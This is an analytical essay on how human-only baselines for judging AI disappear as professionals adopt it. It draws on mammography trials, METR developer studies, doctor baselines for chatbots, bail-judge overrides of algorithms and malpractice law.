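A hospital needs more than perfect labels to decide whether to use an AI. Suppose biopsies and years of follow-up establish that 100 women in a screening programme had breast cancer, and the AI flagged 80 of them. The hospital then knows how often the AI misses cancer, but not whether its radiologists would have found 70 or 90 of the cases on their own, or how many they would have found with the AI's help. To measure the baseline in premise 4, which is how well radiologists perform alone, some radiologists have to read scans without AI.

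### How trials and reader studies supply a baseline

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, and the group without AI is the baseline. In a reader study, the same experts read the same archived cases with and without AI, so each expert serves as their own baseline. Reader studies are much cheaper, partly because researchers include a high proportion of diseased cases, so the experts need to read fewer cases overall. In ordinary screening, a radiologist would have to read well over a hundred mammograms to find one cancer.

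The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends reader studies in its guidance on software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, first issued in 2012. It advises manufacturers to compare doctors who read with the software against doctors who read without it, choose readers who resemble the software's future users, and leave at least four weeks between two readings of the same case so that readers forget it. It also asks them to explain whether the reference standard comes from a biopsy, follow-up or clinicians' opinions and, if it comes from opinions, how many clinicians took part, how experienced they were and how their answers were combined. The advice about choosing readers will get harder to follow, since the typical user will soon have worked with similar software for years.

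A baseline also depends on the conditions under which people work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Half the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The researchers also had the decisions of the radiologists who first read these mammograms in 2010–2013, and the results of the AI working alone.

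| Who flagged the mammogram | Cancers flagged (of 379) | Healthy women flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 241 | 17 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 318 | 126 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 295 | 57 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

The AI alone flagged 20 more cancers than the original radiologists and 57 fewer than the study radiologists, although both groups read the same images without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in this set and became more willing to flag images. The study radiologists also lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original radiologists could consult. Both groups provide genuine baselines, so a vendor could pick whichever suited its product.

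### Software developers who would not work without AI

The best documented case of the gradual loss of a baseline comes from software. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised study of experienced open-source developers. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers overestimated how much AI had helped them by about 40 percentage points on average, so asking them would have given the wrong answer.

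METR started a second study in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results. The study covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they intended to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. METR compared the average time for tasks where AI was allowed with the average for tasks where it wasn't.

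AI cut the time for returning developers by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's time.

The larger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

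A study will underestimate the speed-up from AI if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of her time, but if she withholds those four tasks, the study will measure no saving. METR (2026) therefore considers its figures a probable lower bound on the true speed-up, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected.

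Some of the refusals may instead be due to lower pay. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, and people may accept slow work at $150 that they would refuse at $50. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it changed the pay and the AI tools at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

Other faults were smaller. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some who used AI agents worked on something else while the agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the task took. Some produced work of different quality with AI, so comparing hours missed part of the effect.

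*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a 6% speed-up over all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. This fits METR's account of the bias but gives only a rough idea of its size, because the tasks developers withheld from the experiment were presumably the ones on which they expected to gain most.

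Premise 4 describes a world in which nobody works without AI. METR ran into trouble long before that point. Many people were still willing to work without AI, but they differed from those who refused.

#### What METR did next

METR proposed running shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or giving everyone the same task so that nobody could withhold awkward tasks. It also proposed assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, which would also prevent withholding but would deter even more people from taking part and give less precise results. It planned to rely more on questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

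Persuading people to work without AI might require much higher pay. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied widely, and what workers would pay is a poor guide to the value of tools that mainly benefit their employers. It also expects randomised trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI increases. Trials are still worth paying for because self-reports may be inaccurate. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question, and METR suspects that even these value estimates may be too high.

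METR has since tried the fixed-task design, but gave every participant AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The comparison is clean, and nobody has much reason to refuse to take part. However, it doesn't show how either model compares with a person working without AI.

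A company's own past can also serve as a baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic did not allow most of the most informative evidence to be published. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with METR tentatively attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Much else had changed at Anthropic too, and no group was still working in the old way, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

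In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) avoid some of that guesswork by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They use later adopters to estimate how earlier ones might have done without the tools. They found that AI made coding more productive, but much of the gain was held up in code review, where people had to check and revise more of the work. The method needs firms that haven't adopted yet, so it works well during the changeover but not after every firm has the tools.

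Researchers can measure how far AI steers people without an AI-free comparison group. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent and randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other. This is a copying rate by the method used earlier for mammograms, although it includes analysts whom a good argument persuaded. Researchers can still use this design after everyone has started using AI, but it can't show whether people would have done better alone.

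### Mammography trials with an AI-free arm

Breast screening still has a baseline of work done without AI, the kind METR struggled to keep. MASAI, the Swedish trial that found more cancers with AI, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Radiologists in such a trial can't exclude difficult mammograms the way METR's developers excluded tedious tasks.

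Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the trial's main result, which was 1.55 interval cancers (cancers that surface between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that using AI would lead to no more than 20% more interval cancers, and it did so, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

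This comparison doesn't depend on whether the AI influenced the radiologists, because a tumour that causes symptoms a year later will be found regardless of what they wrote. MASAI is the strongest evidence in this field that people with AI can do better than people without it. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown higher cancer detection.

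A much larger British trial, EDITH, is meant to test this. It will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to the ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three groups, and on control days two NHS experts read the mammograms as usual. The University of Warwick plans to follow the women for four more years. If the groups are equal in size, about 220,000 women will have their mammograms read without AI, so this baseline won't disappear soon.

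Each centre takes part in all three groups, which prevents differences between centres from distorting the result. But many of the same experts will presumably read with AI on one day and without it on another. If using AI changes how they read without it, EDITH's baseline will differ from how those experts would have read before AI arrived.

People who have used AI may do worse when they work without it. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had just solved 12 fraction problems with AI then solved 57% of problems on their own, compared with 73% for people who had never had AI. A second experiment with better controls found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. The effect may wear off, and solving fractions is very different from reading mammograms. But if mammogram readers are affected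 in the same way, an AI could look more useful when compared with readers who have used AI than with readers who never have.

#### When AI reading becomes usual care

Trials normally compare a new method with usual care. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, already treats AI-supported reading as part of the future of mammography. Once hospitals adopt it, the control group in the next trial will have AI too, and the trial will show only whether the new AI system is better than the existing one. A researcher who wanted a control group without AI would have to ask an ethics committee for permission to withhold from some women something that other trials had found beneficial.

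Some women may continue to choose screening without AI. In its patient information for the EDITH trial, the University of Warwick (2026) promises that two experts will read the mammograms of anyone who opts out, without AI. The trial doesn't use those women's data in its results. They would make a poor baseline anyway because, like METR's willing developers, they are self-selected, and they may differ from other women in age, health or other factors that affect cancer risk.

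A hospital could instead keep a baseline within usual care by using the AI only after radiologists have made their own judgments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI was the third reader. If the AI rated an examination as risky enough, radiologists discussed the case even if neither had picked it out. Every woman got the benefit of AI, and the hospital still had two human judgments made without it. However, a hospital that keeps both human readings gives up the workload reduction seen in MASAI, where AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, mostly by letting one radiologist do what two used to do.

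### Doctors' answers as a baseline for chatbots

Developers who test chatbots on medical questions usually have to create their own human baseline. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and an AI judge scores the answers against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI also had physicians answer some of the conversations. Some wrote without AI, and others saw answers from OpenAI's models and tried to improve on them. Those who saw the models' answers could improve on the ones from September 2024 models but not the ones from April 2025 models. Physicians who wrote without AI scored lower than the models.

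The obvious explanation is that the models had become better at this task than the physicians. That may well be right, particularly as models have improved a great deal since. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that the physicians had nothing to add. Suppose a model's answer meets 60 of 100 criteria. If a physician adds eight points the model missed and cuts eight it had right, all of which the criteria reward, the score is still 60, even though she noticed eight real omissions. The physicians might also have barely read the answers, as a radiologist might barely read a draft report. Or the AI judge might favour long, thorough answers over the sort a busy doctor writes.

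If the physician made eight good changes and eight bad ones, a hospital should find out which kinds of change help and keep asking for those. If she was copying, her edited answer is mostly the model's text, and using it as the reference would inflate the model's score, just as copied labels did. Only the answers written without AI remain a separate baseline. But once they score well below the model, a developer has little reason to pay for more of them and will probably compare the next model with the previous one instead.

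### Small losses that add up

Comparing each model only with its predecessor allows small losses to accumulate. Suppose radiologists without AI find 85% of cancers and the first AI finds 90%. The hospital accepts each later model if it is at most two percentage points worse than the one before, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. Five later models could all pass this test while finding 88%, 86%, 84%, 82% and 80% of cancers. The third would already be worse than the radiologists, and the fifth would be ten points worse than the first AI.

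Margins compound when each is set as a percentage of the previous system's rate. If five successors to MASAI's system each passed with an interval cancer rate 20% higher than the one before, the rate would rise by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, from 1.55 to 3.9 per 1,000 women. That is more than double the rate of 1.76 that MASAI found without AI.

How likely this is depends on what "passing" means. If a hospital looks only at the measured score, a model that is truly two points worse will pass about half the time. A proper statistical test is stricter because it requires evidence that the loss is smaller than two points. If the test is large enough to pass an equally good model 90% of the time, it passes a model that is two points worse only 2.5% of the time, so five such losses in a row are almost impossible. But a model that is one point worse still passes about 37% of the time, and a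 developer who submits three such models has about a 75% chance of at least one passing.

Statisticians call this problem biocreep when it occurs in drug trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied it for medical software in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, simple rules for approving updates regularly let performance decline. Rules that limited the number of bad approvals over the whole series of updates prevented the decline and still let most improvements through.

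Real updates usually aim to improve a model, and often do. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009–2018. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists hadn't found, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Among healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, the older version gave its highest score to 25.2%, and the newer one to 31.4%.

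There was no general decline here, and the newer version had the higher AUC. But it seems to have become more like the radiologists, agreeing more often with both their detections and their false alarms, without getting better at finding the cancers they missed. Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so no reader could have found them all. Still, 23 of the 200 moved up to the highest score with the newer version, and 24 moved down from it. A hospital that looked only at the total would not notice that the two versions missed different cancers.

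MASAI tested the older version, and the newer one went on sale in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI reported its interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version today relies on a trial of the older one and a comparison between the two.

### A permanent control group, or a stored one

Froomkin and colleagues considered the most direct remedy, which is to give AI-informed care to only half the population. They thought it was probably a non-starter, because if everyone believes that the AI is better, the control group gets care that everyone believes is worse. They also doubted that anyone could say how large the control group should be or how long to keep it, because an AI never becomes safe from the problems they describe. But they admitted that without a control group, doctors may have nothing to compare the AI with, and so may not notice when it errs or stops improving.

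MASAI's figures give these objections some support. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a control group of 50,000 would have about 70 fewer cancers detected in each screening round. A trial with MASAI's cancer rates would need more than a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in sensitivity. A smaller control group could reveal a severe failure but not the slow losses described above.

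The ethical objection to a control group is weaker while nobody knows whether the AI is better, which is why Sweden could run MASAI and Britain can run EDITH. The people in the control group can also change over time. If a programme chose clinic days at random, as EDITH does, it could spread the burden widely, although this would not help a woman whose cancer was missed on a control day.

Froomkin and colleagues also discuss splitting patients among several AI systems that learn from separate data and periodically exchange their best ideas. No patient would have to go without AI, but they call this only slightly less bad, because each system would learn from less data and might be less accurate. Comparing the systems could expose an error that only one of them makes, but it wouldn't provide a human baseline.

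Comparing AI with stored human decisions avoids most of the ethical problems. The Norwegian mammograms come with the decisions of two radiologists who worked independently and without AI, and a record of who developed cancer over the next two years. A developer can test every new model on these mammograms and compare it with the same radiologists, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. The hospital in the example would have discovered at the third model that it had fallen below 85%.

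Software developers could build something similar. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Researchers would then time people using the latest AI on the same tasks, at around $10,000 for each new model, and nobody would have to repeat the tasks without AI. But the estimates are guesses unless someone has been timed doing the work without AI, and people to do that will be easier to find now than later.

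Old baselines go out of date. The Norwegian radiologists read images from one type of machine, and their decisions don't show how well people would read images from a better one. They also decided which women had biopsies straight away, so, as with any selective labels, the archive lacks immediate biopsy results for the other women. And if developers can train their models on the archive, a model may score well only because it was trained on the answers. A programme would have to keep part of the archive secret and add new unaided readings whenever the scanners or the patients changed.

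Even a well-kept archive can be used only to compare the AI alone with people alone. Hospitals mostly use AI alongside people, and the Norwegian records can't show how a radiologist in 2015 would have reacted to a model released ten years later. To learn how radiologists respond to the new model, a hospital needs radiologists today who will read some cases with it and some without it.

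## Showing that a professional was right to depart from the AI

Suppose an AI reads a mammogram as normal, but the radiologist sees a faint distortion, overrules the AI and calls the woman back. According to premise 5, if everyone works with AI, nobody can show that the radiologist was right. But "right" could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose a radiologist flags a scan that the AI had cleared. Saying she was right could mean that her departure from the AI turned out well, which a single biopsy can show if it finds cancer. It could also mean that the departure was reasonable when she made it. That depends on what she knew at the time and what a competent colleague would have done, so the evidence is the image, her notes and other radiologists' opinions. Or it could mean that departures of this kind have better results than following the AI, so the hospital should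 want her to keep making them. Showing this requires the results of many such departures, including those that turned out badly.

A departure from the AI can have a good outcome even when the reasoning behind it was bad, and vice versa. A radiologist who recalls a woman by mistake, having opened the wrong patient's file, may still find a cancer. One who recalls women for good reasons will usually find no cancer, because most recalled women are healthy.

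A short record of departures is weak evidence of whether a professional does better than the AI when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist has departed from the AI ten times and been right seven times. If each departure were as likely to be wrong as right, she would have a 17% chance of doing at least that well, so a hospital with 20 such radiologists should expect three or four of these records by luck. If she is truly right in 60% of her departures, the hospital needs about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her record from luck, and the vendor may replace the AI before she reaches that number.

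### Right departures become rarer as the AI improves

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, a professional catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly departs from the AI in 2% of the cases it gets right.

| | AI is 95% accurate | AI is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 500 | 100 |
| Right departures | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong departures | 190 | 198 |
| Share of departures that are right | 51% | 17% |
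| Accuracy after her departures | 95.1% | 97.4% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but with the better AI, a supervisor who picked one of her departures at random would find a mistake five times out of six.

If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and she catches a share c of its errors and departs wrongly in a share w of the other cases, the share of her departures that are right is

ce / (ce + w(1 − e))

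This is above one half only if e/(1 − e) exceeds w/c. Here w/c is 0.05, so her departures improve on the AI only if the AI is less than about 95.2% accurate. To break even with the 99% accurate AI, she would have to cut her wrong departures from 2% to 0.4%. She would probably do worse than calculated, because a better AI is likely to have stopped making the errors that people catch easily.

The table counts all errors as equally bad, but missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. With the 99% accurate AI, her departures still do more good than harm if catching an AI error matters, on average, more than about five times as much as avoiding a wrong departure. A hospital has to choose this weight before it can say whether departing from the AI is better than following it.

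With the 95% accurate AI, her departures are right only 51% of the time. Confirming that this rate is above 50% would take about 12,000 departures, and she would need more than 300,000 cases to make that many.

Froomkin and colleagues described the same problem for training data. They wanted doctors to keep reviewing diagnoses partly so that their corrections could help train later models, but doctors have fewer useful corrections to make as the machine becomes more accurate. They add that a wrong override is useless for training the machine, although it might be instructive for medical students.

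### Radiologists who overruled an AI in Singapore

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them all without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. Biopsies or two years of follow-up had established who had cancer, so every disagreement with the AI could be checked against a known answer.

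| Radiologists | Disagreements with the AI | Radiologist was right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 consultants | 319 | 145 | 45% |
| 4 senior residents | 380 | 142 | 37% |
| 9 junior residents | 838 | 278 | 33% |

Goh and colleagues don't say whether these disagreements come from the session with AI or the one without it. This matters because the radiologists could depart from the AI's answer only if they had seen it. Combining each group's disagreements with its sensitivity in the AI session gives the number of cancers the AI missed, which is 51 of 250 for all three groups. Using the sensitivities without AI gives about 56, 73 and 63, but the number should be the same for every group because the AI and the cancers were the same. The radiologists must therefore have seen the AI's answer when they disagreed with it.

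By the same reasoning, the AI raised 23 false alarms, for a total of 74 errors in 500 cases. The consultants corrected 49% of the AI errors they saw, a higher share than the professional in the worked example. But they also departed wrongly in 10% of the cases the AI got right, five times her rate. Their final accuracy was 83.9%, against 85.2% for the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

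Consultants who departed from the AI were right more often when they flagged a mammogram it had passed (66 of 83 readings, or 80%) than when they cleared one it had flagged (79 of 236, or 33%). A hospital that knew only the overall figure of 45% might discourage both kinds of departure.

The 80% would be much lower in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 had cancer, consultants with the same habits would catch about four cancers that the AI missed and wrongly flag about 170 healthy women. Only about 2% of those departures would be right, although finding four more cancers might still justify them. The success rate depends on the patients as well as the professional, so a rate from one setting can't show that a departure in another was right.

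### Judges who override bail algorithms

The largest body of evidence on departures comes from American courts, where many judges see an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk before deciding on bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the law there, judges are meant to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

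A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter than it is, not because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that defendant would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, some judges release 80%, and 10% of those released commit misconduct, while other judges release 90%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Extending that trend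 to a release rate of 100% suggests a misconduct rate of 14%, which is an estimate of what would happen if the algorithm released everyone in the group.

If every judge released 90% of that group, there would be only one point and no line to extend. An earlier method, used by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, also needs decision-makers who differ in leniency. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, simulates jailing those the algorithm ranks riskiest until as many are jailed as under a stricter judge, and compares the remaining misconduct with the misconduct under that judge. A hospital could use either method if it assigned scans to radiologists at random and some recalled many more women than others, but not if all of them recalled whomever the AI flagged.

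The bail judges differed a lot, and most did badly. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, notes that the study had only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

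Nobody could have identified those six from a log of overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that the successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

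*Man and machine* also cites several other studies in which judges often overrode algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people are typically wrong about when to depart from algorithms. It relies partly on laboratory experiments, and on courts where judges mostly departed to jail more people. A judge who does that may be pursuing an aim the algorithm ignores. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal. Angelova and colleagues could set this aside because the law in the city they studied allowed judges only one aim, but doctors and sentencing judges often have several.

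Angelova and colleagues cite two studies that differ on whether doctors have good reason to depart from guidelines. In one, most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment. In the other, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

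### Child-welfare screeners who were shown faulty scores

More encouraging evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The county later discovered that the system had been reading some of those records incorrectly and showing workers wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

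The system labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. They still sent only 66% of these cases for investigation, and 57% of those where the fault had caused the label. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise.

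Later investigations supported many of these departures. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. The county has no such results for the families it didn't investigate. The decision to offer services is also a professional judgment, although the social worker makes it after visiting the family.

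These workers did better than most of the bail judges, but they had an easier task because they were correcting faulty data and could see the correct data in another system. Their decisions tracked the correctly calculated score more closely than the one on the screen. The comparison doesn't show that they could have beaten the correct score, as a few judges beat theirs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* names errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as good reasons to let people override an algorithm.

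The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If Froomkin and colleagues are right, the later hires would do worse, but this study can't test that because it ended in December 2017, 16 months after the score was introduced.

### Testing whether experts know something the AI doesn't

An expert can be less accurate than an AI overall and still know things that are missing from its inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a way to test for this. The test uses pairs of cases with identical inputs to the algorithm. If the expert adds nothing, her answers within a pair are unrelated to the outcomes, so swapping them at random should make her no less accurate on average. If almost every random swap makes her less accurate, she must be using information that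 the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a hospital finds 100 pairs of patients in which both patients had the same inputs to the algorithm, but the doctor admitted one and sent the other home. In each pair, exactly one patient turned out to need treatment. A doctor whose judgment added nothing would admit the right patient in about 50 pairs, and would have about a 0.2% chance of doing so in 65 or more. If the hospital's doctor got 65 right, that would be strong evidence that she had useful information that wasn't in the algorithm's inputs.

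Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors' decisions to admit patients contained information that a standard risk score did not, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. If so, a hospital that automated the decision would lose information it could have used to improve the score.

The test shows that experts have useful information, but not that they know when to act on it. In the bail study, the successful judges used such information well and the others used it badly. The test also needs the outcome for both patients in a pair, so it is vulnerable to selective labels. It is hard to apply to images because no two scans are identical. It also can't detect the knowledge of someone who copies the AI, because she gives both patients in a pair the same answer, so swapping the answers changes nothing.

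### Proving it in court

A court usually asks whether a departure was reasonable when the professional made it. In an American malpractice case, the patient normally needs another doctor to testify about what a competent colleague would have done. If custom sets the standard and every doctor follows the AI, there are no doctors working without it who could describe a different practice.

A doctor who overrules the AI risks a lawsuit if the patient comes to harm, even if her decision was plausible. If she follows the AI when she should have overruled it, Froomkin and colleagues think the patient will find her error "much harder" to prove once the AI alone is the standard of care. Both effects discourage doctors from overruling the AI, which leaves less evidence about whether overruling it would have been right.

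Bail judges seem to respond to similar incentives. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because the judge can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. A decision that agrees with the AI may therefore be weak evidence that the judge thought the AI was correct.

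Malpractice claims have lacked witnesses before. Until fairly late in the twentieth century, American doctors were reluctant to testify against one another. Froomkin and colleagues describe how this reluctance, together with rules that compared doctors only with their neighbours, greatly limited malpractice claims. A doctor could also defend herself by showing that a respectable minority of the profession did the same. That defence still exists where experts dispute which method is best, but it doesn't generally protect doctors who refuse to adopt a demonstrably better method.

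Courts can also find a whole profession at fault. In 1974, in *Helling v. Carey*, the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have tested a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test patients that young. A court could in principle likewise find that doctors should have overruled an AI. But the judges in *Helling* were considering a cheap, established test whose value they could easily grasp, and no other court followed the decision directly.

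English law gives doctors more room to depart from an AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that an AI's better average record can't settle whether a doctor acted reasonably. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, or may do worse on patients like hers. Under the 1957 *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The later *Bolitho* decision requires this opinion to have a logical basis.

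In Berz's view, doctors can have a duty to use an AI or follow its advice only if regulators have approved it and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to the NHS, has endorsed it. Doctors must also be able to understand in clinical terms why it made a recommendation. A doctor may still depart from an AI that meets these conditions, but she has to explain why. Unease or a few bad experiences are not enough, but evidence that the AI's training data don't fit her patients might be.

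Such an explanation doesn't need support from a colleague who works without AI. If a doctor recalled a woman because of a palpable lump, anyone can see why that was reasonable. The doctor's decision is harder to explain when she and the AI assessed the same image and she simply saw something in it. Under *Bolam*, she would then want other experts to say that they might have seen it too, and their opinion carries less weight if none of them ever reads an image without AI.

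Berz stresses that English courts are reluctant to decide what happened to one person from figures about a population. A court may therefore hesitate to infer that a particular departure from the AI was probably a mistake, even if, as in the earlier calculation, only 17% of departures from a 99% accurate AI are right. This reluctance protects a doctor who has good reasons particular to her patient, and it means that a patient can't win just by showing that the AI is usually right.

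Missing records can also affect how a court weighs evidence. Berz describes a case in which the court treated a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out required noise measurements. She argues that courts could likewise draw conclusions against a hospital that fails to keep an AI's outputs or to record how its doctors used them. The European AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A missed cancer often takes longer than that to cause symptoms, so a hospital that kept logs only for the legal minimum might delete the AI's output before anyone knew it mattered.

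### Whether such proof is impossible

Premise 5 is too strong, because evidence can often show that a single departure turned out well. In Singapore, biopsies showed that consultants were right in 66 readings when they flagged cancers the AI had missed. In Allegheny County, a corrected calculation showed that the displayed score was wrong. Neither check required anyone who had worked without AI.

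Other experts can also re-read the case. Their agreement with the professional is the strongest evidence if they don't know what either the AI or the professional decided, and if they learned to read such images without that AI. A newer model can also show that a departure was right if it was trained on independent labels or biopsy results. But if its training labels contain the older model's error, it will repeat that error, and the two models' agreement won't show that the professional was wrong.

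Some departures are easier to check than others. When a radiologist recalls a woman whom the AI passed, the recall leads to further tests. There may be no further tests if she clears a woman whom the AI flagged, and a mistake may take years to appear. A hospital that counts only departures with a quick result will therefore learn mostly about decisions to investigate further. If a professional departs from the AI on the choice of treatment or the meaning of a contract, there may never be a clear result.

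It is harder still to show that a certain kind of departure leads to better outcomes than following the AI, and here the premise is closer to the truth. This takes many departures, known outcomes both when professionals followed the AI and when they didn't, and often professionals who differ from one another. All of these become scarcer as more people follow an accurate AI. A trial could still test this by randomly assigning whether doctors may overrule the AI and comparing outcomes for all patients. But it would need to be very large if doctors seldom overruled the AI, and it would measure only departures by doctors who already work with AI.

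### Learning from recorded overrides

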